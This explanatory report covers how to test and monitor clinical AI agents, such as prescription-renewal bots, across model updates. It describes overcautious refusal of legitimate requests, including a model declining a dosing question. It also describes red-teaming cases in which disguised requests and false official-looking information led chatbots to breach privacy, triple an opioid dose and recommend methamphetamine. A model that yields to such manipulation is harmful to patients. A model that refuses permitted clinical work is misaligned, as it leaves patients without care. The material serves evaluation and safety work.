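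The median failure rate was 94%, and the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions. But a single error in up to five rounds counted as a failure. Most models failed within three rounds, and three independent attempts, each with a 61% chance of causing an error, would cause at least one error 94% of the time. The most effective alteration was reversing the question, which Pan and colleagues class as clinically implausible. Two physicians who checked samples of the altered questions judged 14% of those with extra answer options to be invalid, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable answers.

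The second test is closer to clinical practice. It used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set that physicians wrote for OpenAI, and the six models that did best on those cases. For each case, the testing agent picked a criterion that the model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and altered the case once to try to make the model fail that criterion. This worked 76% of the time on average. Some of those answers might have changed even without the alteration, and rerunning the original cases would show how many.

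The headline privacy figure involved no attack. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that a careless member of staff might make, such as asking for a sick note that reveals the diagnosis. On average, the models produced text that would breach privacy rules in 86% of these scenarios. An explicit instruction to follow privacy law lowered this to 67%. When the testing agents then disguised the requests, for example as acts of kindness, the average rose to 91%. For a clinic, the 86% is probably the most useful of the three figures, since careless requests are far more common than disguised ones.

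To test for bias, the agents changed details in 415 clinical scenarios that doctors had selected or written to bring out bias, but kept the underlying disease the same. Adding one sentence that appealed to authority, habit or fear of litigation shifted the models' recommendations in 81% of tests. Changing the patient's ethnicity, housing, income or gender did so in 24%, as did changing the patient's language or emotional tone. The 81% figure therefore mainly measures how easily a remark can sway a model, not how often the model discriminates between groups.

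The hallucination test used 131 prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always made things up. A detector built from language models found errors in 62.6% of answers from proprietary models and 72.5% from open ones, or about 67% overall. The reported figure of 74% seems to come from a statistical correction for the detector's mistakes. Because the prompts were chosen for having caused hallucinations, neither the 67% nor the 74% is an estimate of how often a model invents facts in everyday use.

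These percentages are all more than a year old. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) tests eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on altered medical scenarios and adds problems that arise when a model is connected to other systems. Even those models have successors, so a clinic can reuse the test designs but can't assume that a published failure rate describes the model it rents.

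### Simulated patients

Testers can check how an agent takes a history by having a second language model play the patient. A fixed list of questions can't test this, because each question the agent asks depends on the patient's last answer. The simulated patient also lets a new version hold its own conversations, which it can't do while it runs alongside the old version with its replies hidden.

In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a simulator plays the patient. For each reply, it receives the complete case record and the conversation so far, while the system under test has only what the patient reveals. Instructions about the patient's manner are separate from the clinical facts, so a tester can change how the patient talks without changing the right diagnosis.

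*PersonaChatBench* (October 2026) has the same separation in its health cases, 175 with a patient speaking and 25 with a caregiver. It splits each case into an opening message, a private list of facts, and material that only the graders see. The simulated patient can't claim to have no allergies if the source doesn't mention them. Without that rule, the simulator might invent a reassuring answer, and the agent would be right to rely on it.

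The facts about the woman on lisinopril would stay the same in every test. In one conversation, she mentions her dizziness and the new drug from the other clinic. In the other three, she says only that she's "not quite right" and waits for questions, insists that she's leaving on holiday tonight, or mistakes the new drug for a vitamin. The correct outcome is always referral to a clinician. If the old version refers her in all four conversations and the new one fails to do so when she is vague, the testers have found a regression and know which patient behaviour caused it.

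Vagueness deserves its own test because an agent that asks fewer questions after an update might still do well with talkative patients. Earlier simulators varied patients' language ability, personality, memory and confusion. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds patients who describe symptoms vaguely and leave out details until asked.

The simulator can also distort the comparison. If its model changes between tests, the simulated patient may volunteer more or less information, which will change the agent's score. Testers should pin the simulator's model version, as they would an automated judge's, and have clinicians read some of the conversations for facts that the patient gave away too readily. Pinning won't make the simulated patients realistic. Hyperscribe's synthetic visits, for example, were overly polished.

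### Mindgard's report on Doctronic

In March 2026, the security company Mindgard published a report on a chatbot made by Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), Mindgard's testers posed as hostile users and gave the chatbot false information that looked official. The chatbot then repeated false claims about vaccines, tripled a dose of an opioid painkiller and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard said it told Doctronic about the flaws in January and received an automated message that the issue was resolved. When it wrote again to say the flaws remained, the ticket closed a second time.

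The testers had used Doctronic's public chatbot, not the pilot system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the pilot system is structured differently. He said it takes medications from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases and works from a fixed list of 190 drugs that includes no controlled substances. He added that unsafe text in one person's session doesn't authorise a prescription or affect other users. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company couldn't prove or disprove that another version of the chatbot existed.

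Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy largely agreed with Doctronic. In an update to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it acknowledged potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use but said the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. At the time, a clinician still had to authorise every renewal.

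These replies answer the opioid example well. If ordinary code refuses any drug that isn't on the list, it will block an unlisted opioid whatever the model outputs. They answer the wider concern less well, because hostile users are not typical users and neither reply includes results from the same attacks on the pilot system. Each party also has an interest in the outcome. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, Doctronic sells the agent, and the state approved the pilot.

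How far such a finding transfers depends on what the two systems share. If both use the same foundation model, the pilot's model might accept the same false information, but the drug list and dose checks would limit what it could do with that information and might make the fault harmless. These safeguards give less protection where the agent has to rely on the patient's answers. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the agent must screen for new side effects, but a patient who wants tablets quickly can deny having any. The pilot agent also reads medical records, so it may have faults that testing the public chatbot wouldn't reveal.

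An attack test on the pilot system itself would be better evidence. The state office was exploring third-party auditors in June, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). The result would still apply only to the configuration tested, and Michelle Mello of Stanford warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that vendors may significantly change a tool after it is accepted, with less scrutiny than it first received.

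### Repeating the attacks on a new version

Pan and colleagues want every model update to trigger an automatic round of DAS. Chang and colleagues' results show why old prompts are worth repeating. In their exercise, about 80 clinicians, students and technical staff produced 376 prompts. GPT-3.5 gave inappropriate answers to 25.8% of them, GPT-4 to 16.5%, and GPT-4 with internet access to 17.8%. The later GPT-4o did worse than either version of GPT-4, with inappropriate answers to 20.4%.

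On 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 answered appropriately and at least one newer model didn't. Chang and colleagues report this as 21.5% of all prompts, but it is 29% of the 279 that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because each model answered each prompt only once and more than one newer model could fail.

Replaying only the attacks that worked can make an update look better than it is. Suppose testers find 40 attacks that work on the old renewal agent, and only ten of them work on the new one. The drop may overstate the improvement because the testers fitted those attacks to the old version. If they spend the same effort attacking the new version from scratch and find 38 that work, the two versions are about equally easy to attack. The vendor should also keep the attacks that failed on the old version, since only those can reveal a new weakness when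 replayed. Each attack should be run more than once, as with ordinary cases.

Testers should attack the complete agent, with its safeguards on, in a copy of the system that holds invented patients and can't send real orders. They can then record how far each attack gets. In a hypothetical example, they run the same 200 attacks on the agent's old and updated versions.

| Result | Old version | New version |
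|---|---|---|
| The model writes something unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| The agent tries to make an unsafe renewal | 12 | 12 |
| The safeguard blocks the renewal | 11 | 8 |
| The order reaches the test pharmacy | 1 | 4 |

A test of the model alone would show that the update halved failures. But the complete agent let through four unsafe orders, up from one before the update, perhaps because the new model sometimes writes its form in a layout that the safeguard can't read. The increase could be due to chance, but an engineer can read all four traces to find out. The vendor should also test the model with the safeguards off, because a strong safeguard can hide the fact that the model has become easier to mislead.

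### Fixed and fresh attacks

A fixed set of attacks lets developers compare versions, but it loses value once they train against it. The developers of *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a Chinese medical model, built about 10,000 adversarial questions to make it more robust. This is a sensible use of known attacks, and Pan and colleagues also recommend training on the failures that DAS finds. However, a model trained on an attack will probably resist it but may still fail against a different one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could overfit to DAS itself, which has six robustness alterations, four privacy disguises and four bias strategies.

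They suspect that models have already learned to ignore misleading remarks in the familiar format of exam questions. They write that such remarks had little effect on those questions but a strong effect on their new bias scenarios. This evidence is shaky, because their results section describes the same kind of remark as highly effective on the exam questions.

Fresh attacks avoid the problem but can vary in difficulty. If 10% of last year's attacks worked and 20% of this year's do, the agent may be weaker or the testers may have improved. Testers can tell which by running the new attacks on both versions, as long as the old version is still available. A vendor can therefore keep a fixed set of attacks for comparison, withhold part of it from its engineers, and add fresh attacks at each update.

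*System for Validating Medical Software Algorithms With Closed-Loop Adversarial Persona Generation* (Singh, 2026) proposes generating adversarial test cases automatically. One language model simulates users, another judges the answers, and a third looks for patterns in the failures and creates new simulated users to exploit them. The paper describes a design and reports no experiment. Such a loop would tend to search for failures similar to those the judging model can already detect, so people who know the clinic still need to add cases.

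### Refusals of legitimate requests

An agent that refused every request would pass every attack test, so testers also need legitimate requests that resemble the attacks, such as one from a patient who really has lost her tablets or a clinician asking about the safe limit for an opioid. In Chang and colleagues' exercise, GPT-4 declined to say what dose of the antidepressant mirtazapine to give a 92-year-old woman with insomnia and depression, and the reviewers counted the refusal as a failure.

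Even a small rise in refusals of legitimate requests can outweigh the benefit of stopping more attacks. Suppose one in 1,000 renewal requests is hostile, and a stricter prompt stops 90% of hostile requests but also 2% of legitimate ones. For every 1,000 requests, it would stop about one hostile user and 20 ordinary patients.

If the agent passes those 20 to a clinician, reviewing them takes about an hour at three minutes each. If it just refuses, some patients may run out of medicine. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, raised this risk with MedCity News when he argued for balancing safeguards against access to drugs. Testers should count referrals and flat refusals separately, and check whether an update makes the agent refuse more often when patients write in a second language or sound upset.

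### Success under attack and harm to patients

A success rate under attack is a share of the attempts that testers chose to make. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, an attack succeeded if it moved the output in the intended direction, which could mean a suppressed Covid-19 result or merely an extra field in a report. To get from there to harm, a clinic would need several more numbers. For one type of attack, the expected number of patients harmed in a week is

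$$H = N \times a \times s \times u \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $a$ is the share that involve this type of attack, $s$ is the success rate, $u$ is the share of successes that get past the safeguards, and $h$ is the share of those that injure someone. An adversarial test estimates $s$ for the attacks it used, and $u$ if it covers the whole agent. It doesn't measure $a$ or $h$.

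How often each kind of input occurs can change which failure to fix first. Suppose a hostile attack causes an unsafe decision 90% of the time but appears in one request in 10,000, while vague answers cause one only 2% of the time but appear in one request in five. At 1,000 requests a week, the attack would cause about one unsafe decision every 11 weeks, and vague answers would cause four a week. The clinic should first fix how the agent asks questions, unless the safeguards catch far more of the errors caused by vague answers or those errors are much less harmful.

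The share of hostile requests can also change suddenly, because someone who finds a working attack can repeat it or post it online. A clinic can reasonably tolerate an uncommon error in a harmless message for a while. But if an attack gets an unsafe prescription past every safeguard, the clinic should suspend automatic renewals until the vendor has fixed the fault, even if such attacks have been rare.

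## Continuous monitoring compared with one-time audits

Release tests and simulated attacks end before most patients encounter the new version. After that, a clinic can check the agent with a one-time audit, continuous monitoring or both.

Auditors can read whole records and choose their own definition of an error, which routine measurement can't do. Outside auditors also have less reason to protect the vendor. But an audit's results cover only the version and the patients studied. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) calls a validation "only a single snapshot in time". Monitoring adds results from later dates and current patients, and a rule for when somebody has to act.

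### The audit of the Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, which is not an agent, produces a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

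Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by detecting signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. The auditors used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. Epic replied in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives. But a higher threshold can't catch the cases the model missed,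 and it would usually cause the model to miss more.

Monitoring alone might never have exposed this problem, because missed cases produce no alerts for staff to see. A hospital that tracked Epic's own measure every week could have recorded steady, reassuring results for years, since repeating the measurement would not have corrected its poor definition.

The Michigan result didn't apply equally to all hospitals. A *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* put the pooled AUC at 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic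 sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had switched to the new version. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

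The new version of the sepsis model still needed local checking. Catching 60% of sepsis cases would have required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overload its staff with alerts. For predictions 12 hours ahead, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The data began when each site switched to the new version and covered only two months at Emory, so the study can't show how the model will perform in later years.

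Hospitals do not have to act on a published audit. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan audit, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic figures reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, had moved to the second.

### How long a bad update goes unnoticed

The renewal agent handles 1,000 requests a week. If a silent update raises its rate of serious errors from 1% to 3%, the agent will make 20 more serious errors a week.

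If the clinics relied on a yearly audit that was certain to catch the change, the update would run for 26 weeks on average before the audit, since it could come at any point in the year. This would cause about 520 extra errors. A quarterly review with the same certainty would cut this to six and a half weeks and about 130 errors. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews and rules fixed in advance, such as revalidating a model if its AUC falls below 0.72.

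Alternatively, clinicians could read 100 randomly chosen cases every week and raise an alarm if they find four or more serious errors. If the error rate is $p$, the chance of an alarm in any week is

$$P(X\ge 4)=1-\sum_{x=0}^{3}\binom{100}{x}p^x(1-p)^{100-x}$$

At a 3% error rate, the chance of an alarm each week is 35%. The alarm takes 2.8 weeks on average, during which the agent makes about 57 extra errors, but about one time in 20 it takes more than seven weeks. At the normal error rate of 1%, the chance is 1.8% a week, or roughly one false alarm a year.

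The weekly review covers 5,200 cases a year, which takes clinicians 260 hours at three minutes each. An audit that used the same hours to read 5,200 recent cases at once could estimate a 3% error rate to within about half a percentage point, while a single week's sample could easily be off by three points. The weekly review still gives a much earlier warning, without requiring clinicians to read more cases.

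Continuous monitoring has less of an advantage over one-time audits when the supplier announces the update, because clinics can then schedule an audit for the change instead of waiting for the next annual one.

### Where to set the alarm

The four-error rule is a simple control chart. Factories and laboratories use these charts to plot a series of results against limits based on how the process normally behaves. Lowering the limit catches a bad update sooner but causes more false alarms.

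| Alarm rule, for 100 cases a week | Average wait after the update | Extra errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors in a week | 1.7 weeks | 34 | Four a year |
| 4 or more errors in a week | 2.8 weeks | 57 | One a year |
| 5 or more errors in a week | 5.5 weeks | 110 | One every five or six years |
| Running total reaches 3 | 3.4 weeks | 68 | One every three years |

The last row uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each week the clinic adds the number of errors to a running total, subtracts two, and never lets the total fall below zero:

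$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-2)$$

Three weeks with three errors each would bring the running total to 3 and set off the alarm, whereas none of those weeks would trigger the four-error rule. The running total takes slightly longer than the four-error rule to catch this update, but it raises a third as many false alarms.

Repeated testing makes false alarms hard to avoid. A clinic that ran an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. If it tracked 20 measures and each raised one false alarm a year, staff would face one every two or three weeks and might start ignoring them. It's better to let only a few measures trigger action and use the rest to find the cause.

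The clinic should also decide beforehand how it will respond to an alarm. For the renewal agent, the clinic could suspend automatic renewals and have clinicians read another 300 cases. They would expect to find about nine serious errors if the rate had risen to 3% and about three if it hadn't, so a day or two of reading would usually show whether it had risen.

### The case for formal tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that current monitoring is mostly manual, sporadic and reactive. They want hospitals to treat it as a series of hypothesis tests with known error rates. One kind of test asks whether the data have changed, for instance because the patients are older or because the same symptoms now point to a different disease. Another asks whether performance has fallen by more than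 a tolerable amount, $\tau$:

$$H_0: M_0-M_1\le\tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_0-M_1>\tau$$

Here $M_0$ is performance before deployment and $M_1$ is performance now. A further test checks whether errors have moved to different kinds of patient, which can reveal harm to one group while the average stays level.

This approach is appealing because nobody can reinterpret a week of bad results after seeing them. Dolin and colleagues compare it with three alternatives. Models that continually retrain themselves need a constant supply of labels and leave no stable version to inspect. Bayesian methods for estimating when a change occurred depend on prior assumptions that clinics can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which track how unusual new cases look, tend to react only after predictions have become less certain.

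But a formal test can be slow to detect a problem. If the clinics tolerated a rise of one percentage point from a known error rate of 1%, a test at the 5% level would need at least six errors in a week's 100 cases to signal a problem. An update that tripled the error rate to 3% would produce that many errors in only 8% of weeks. Dolin and colleagues also describe the test above as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but that would require a non-inferiority test.

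The proposal covers only predictive models and explicitly excludes language models, whose varying outputs and changing prompts raise problems it doesn't handle yet. Clinics can apply the performance tests to an agent if clinicians mark each sampled decision as right or wrong. The tests for changed data are harder to apply to an agent, for the same reason that AEGIS's drift score is.

### An error in every 1,000 requests

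The weekly sample works for an error rate of 3% but not for rare errors. If the update causes a new kind of dangerous renewal once in every 1,000 requests, one patient a week receives it. The sample has about a 10% chance of including that patient. Even if it does, the alarm probably would not go off, because the total error rate has risen only from 1% to 1.1%. The alarm would take 40 weeks on average, hardly sooner than the 54 weeks for a false alarm.

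Reading more random cases takes a lot of clinician time. Targeted review takes less if the clinic can guess which cases are likely to contain errors. Suppose the new error affects only patients who recently started a drug at another clinic, and 20 requests a week come from such patients. Clinicians who read all 20 would spend an extra hour a week and see the error about once a week.

If nobody has anticipated a danger, the clinic depends on reports from people who happen to notice it, such as a pharmacist who questions an order. One report can be enough to start a search of the logs for similar cases, but reports can't show how often the problem occurs. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a scoping review on medical devices, lists under-reporting, missing denominators and late signals among the weaknesses of data collected after a product goes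 on sale.

### Signals from every request

Clinicians can read only a sample, but software can log some signals for all 1,000 requests.

Inputs are the earliest place to look for signs of a problem. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, recommends controls to ensure that the data reaching an AI system are complete and in the expected format. For the renewal agent, 20% of retrieved medication lists might normally include a drug from another clinic. If that figure fell to 12% in one week, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The new model may have stopped requesting outside drugs, as in the spironolactone example. But a change in the inputs doesn't prove that the agent's decisions have got worse, because patients and their medicines also change.

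A log of the agent's actions can reveal a silent update within days. It can show how many questions the agent asks, which tools it calls and how often a call fails. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests also tracking the tokens, cost and response time of each query to detect possible changes in the model's behaviour. If an agent's answers suddenly become half as long, the change is worth investigating even if every answer seems fine.

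The number of escalations relates more directly to safety. If the agent normally passes 200 requests a week to clinicians and every one of the 20 extra errors is a missed escalation, the count falls to about 180. That drop is within ordinary weekly variation (a standard deviation of about 13), but the shortfall of 80 over four weeks would stand out. If the update also sent 20 harmless requests a week to clinicians, however, the count would stay at 200 and wouldn't show either change.

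Overrides, where a clinician rejects or edits what the agent proposed, are easy to count and come from people who know the patient. But clinicians can only override proposals they see, so an agent that renews prescriptions on its own produces no overrides for the renewals that matter most. A fall in overrides could also mean either that the agent has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking its proposals.

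### Clinicians who stop checking

The override rate is roughly the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that clinicians notice. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3% while growing trust lowers the share noticed from 90% to 30%, the override rate stays at 0.9%, and a chart of overrides would not show the increase in errors.

Missed errors can also weaken the weekly sample. If reviewers notice only half the errors, a true error rate of 3% looks like 1.5%. The four-error alarm would then take nearly 16 weeks on average to go off instead of about three, and the agent would make over 300 extra errors in that time instead of 57.

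Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias, over-reliance and loss of skill limit human oversight, and recommend that developers experiment with ways to counter them. The renewal clinics could mix a few old cases with known errors into the review pile and count how many errors the reviewers catch. Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the agent's. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest that clinicians regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI. That would help after an alarm too, since a clinic can't easily switch an agent off if its staff have forgotten how to do the work.

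### Outcomes that arrive late or disappear

Patient outcomes matter most, but they often appear too late to serve as an alarm. If an update causes 20 extra wrong renewals a week and the harm from each shows up in a blood test eight weeks later, the agent makes 160 extra errors before the first one becomes visible. Many errors also cause no visible harm. If one in 50 led to a hospital admission, the update would cause two admissions every five weeks, which would be hard to spot among the patients' ordinary admissions.

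Good care can also make a model's measured performance look worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) studies models that predict an event so that clinicians can prevent it. When clinicians succeed, the event never happens and the alert looks like a false alarm. In the paper's simulations, measured performance fell steeply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model hadn't changed.

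For example, a model monitors 1,000 patients and raises an alert for 100, of whom 50 would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians treat them and prevent 30 of the 50 cases. Only 20 of the 100 alerts now look correct, so the model's apparent precision is 20% when its true precision is 50%. Ansari and colleagues correct for this with

$$\text{true precision}=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

where $D$ is the event, $A$ is an alert and $CE(M)$ is the change in the overall event rate that the model brings about. Here that change is −30 in 1,000, or −0.03, and the share of patients with alerts is 0.1, so the formula gives 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50.

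The correction recovered the true values in simulation. However, it requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and no test can confirm that the estimate accounts for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. The correction also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient. A clinic could instead withhold the alerts from a random group of patients, which would give a clean comparison but could put those patients at risk.

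Renewal agents have the same difficulty. If the agent refers the woman on lisinopril and a clinician stops her spironolactone, her potassium stays normal and the referral looks unnecessary in the outcome data. A clinician who reads the case would see that the referral was right.

### Control samples for a rented model

Hospital laboratories regularly test their analysers with a control sample, a material with a known value. If the reading falls outside set limits, staff fix the machine before they report patients' results. In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Harada (2026) tried to build an equivalent check for a model that a supplier can change without notice.

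The panel consists of 190 forced choices. In each one, the model has to imagine two things as solid objects of the same size and pick the harder one. Ten are materials ranging from marshmallow to steel, and five are ideas that come up in sensitive conversations with patients: life, kindness, silence, justice and death. The model answers in a fixed format and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. Harada then uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a hardness $\theta_i$ such that

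$$\Pr(\text{choose } i \text{ over } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

On this scale, marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100. These fixed points make results from different dates comparable, as known values do in a laboratory.

On March 25, 2026, ChatGPT 5.4 placed life at 6, kindness at 14, silence at 21, justice at 76 and death at 87. It made the same choice each time in all 64 pairs that appeared more than once. Changing the language or tone of the surrounding text reversed none of the choices in a separate check, but recasting the task more broadly reversed three out of 36. A model running on local hardware was less consistent. It made the same choice each time in 58 of the 64 repeated pairs and rated a polycarbonate sheet harder than steel, which Harada treats as a warning sign.

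Nobody has yet shown that the panel detects an update. Harada ran it in a single session and never repeated it across a known version change. The perfect agreement may also overstate the model's consistency, because the model could have copied its earlier answers if they were still in its context. An earlier pilot scored silence at 50 and ranked life above kindness, so a clinic would need to run an unchanged model many times to learn how much the scores vary without an update.

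Harada concedes that the comparison with a laboratory also has a limit. A potassium control sample tests whether the laboratory measures potassium correctly, but the imagined hardness of death has no known connection with patient safety. A shift would be a reason to run clinical tests but would not itself be evidence of harm.

Renewal clinics could have the agent process the same 50 invented requests every night, including borderline ones, in a copy of the system that can't send orders. If the agent's decisions change and the vendor has altered nothing, the model's supplier has probably changed something. If the decisions stay the same while errors among real patients rise, the cause is more likely to be a change in the patients, the records or the tools.

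### One task at a time, or one capability across many

Hospitals usually monitor each AI tool separately. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this makes sense for older models but not for language models. A sepsis model learns from one set of patients, so its developers should expect its performance to decline as patients change. A language model wasn't trained for any particular hospital task, and many of a hospital's tools may use the same model. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring each capability, such as summarising, translating or extracting information, by combining the results of every tool that uses that capability.

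In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same model in three tools, which write discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each tool occasionally omits something, but too rarely to raise concern. When the hospital combines the reports on all three tools, it discovers that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and one fix solves the problem for all of them.

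Pooling results from three tools can make a shared fault easier to detect. If omissions normally affect 2% of documents and reviewers find four in 100 from each tool, a count that high would occur by chance 14% of the time for any one tool. Twelve or more in the combined 300 would occur only about 2% of the time. Pooling can make a fault harder to detect when only one tool is failing. If that tool has five omissions and the others have two each, five or more in 100 would occur by chance 5% of the time, but nine or more in 300 would occur about 15% of the time.

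Another reason to keep monitoring by task is that the same capability can be safe in one tool and dangerous in another. A missing drug, for example, matters more in a renewal decision than in a billing summary. An agent can also fail because its steps fit together badly, even if each capability works. Helsedirektoratet starts from the individual system's intended clinical purpose and calls for more extensive monitoring of systems with more autonomy.

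Kellogg and colleagues accept part of this. They say that the riskiest uses, such as treatment recommendations with no human involved, need their own oversight, and one fix may not work for every task. They also admit that their list of capabilities is incomplete and that monitoring would be costly. Their paper proposes this approach but includes no data from a hospital that has tried it.

The dispute is therefore mostly about the less risky tools. An agent that renews prescriptions needs its own error count and alarm under either approach. Capability monitoring would still help clinics that use the agent when a supplier changes a model. The change reaches every tool built on that model at once, so a fault in the visit notes could be the first warning of a problem with renewals.

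### What hospitals do and can afford

Few published figures show how much monitoring takes place. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some other manufacturers may monitor their tools without publishing a plan. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, asserts that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that surveillance rarely gets funding.

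Some large health systems have built monitoring programmes. Vanderbilt researchers have described the design of the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (cited in Kellogg and colleagues' 2025 preprint). Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. It used to track them in Word documents and spreadsheets, and vendors' reports covered one feature at a time, so the features were hard to compare.

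Inova now uses a platform that it helped the company Signal 1 develop. At first, Inova's staff chose data connections and measures separately for each tool. This took so long that they and Signal 1 created standard sets, which Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs. Adding tools to the monitoring part of the platform took roughly six to eight weeks.

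Mount Sinai in New York uses AI for more than 100 purposes and built about a third of the tools itself. A separate assurance lab tests the higher-risk tools before release and monitors them afterwards. For each one, staff may have to map the workflow, design and run tests, and set up the monitoring. Mount Sinai is trying the Signal 1 platform on four very different technologies to see whether the platform can match the lab's work with less staff time. The hospital had been using it for only six weeks when TechTarget spoke to its leaders, who gave no results or costs.

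A clinic with one renewal agent can manage five hours of reading a week. Doing the same for each of Inova's 70 features would take 350 hours a week, or about nine full-time clinicians, and a year of growth at the current pace would triple that. A large system therefore has to reserve weekly clinical review for tools that can seriously hurt someone and rely on automatic signals for most of the others. For smaller organisations, Kellogg and colleagues suggest a "lite" version with core safety checks, simple sampling and manual review. They also want institutions that use the same model to share the errors they find, which would require common log formats but no exchange of patient data.

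## Staged clinician review in Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah's AI prescribing pilots use staged review, in which clinicians check every decision at first and fewer as good results accumulate. Clinicians can read every case only while an agent handles few of them. The main measure is concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician agrees with the agent's decision.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign agreements that temporarily suspend specific licensing rules for one company. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them. Each prescribing pilot has three stages. In the first, a clinician checks every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the agent sends prescriptions directly and clinicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, clinicians review only a sample.

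### The three agreements

The terms for Doctronic come from Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. The terms for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, come from a Utah Department of Commerce summary. Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. Its pass marks come from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), and its patient counts come from HealthDay (2026).

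| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals from a list of 192 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs | First prescriptions and renewals for acne |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
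| Pass mark | No number set | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

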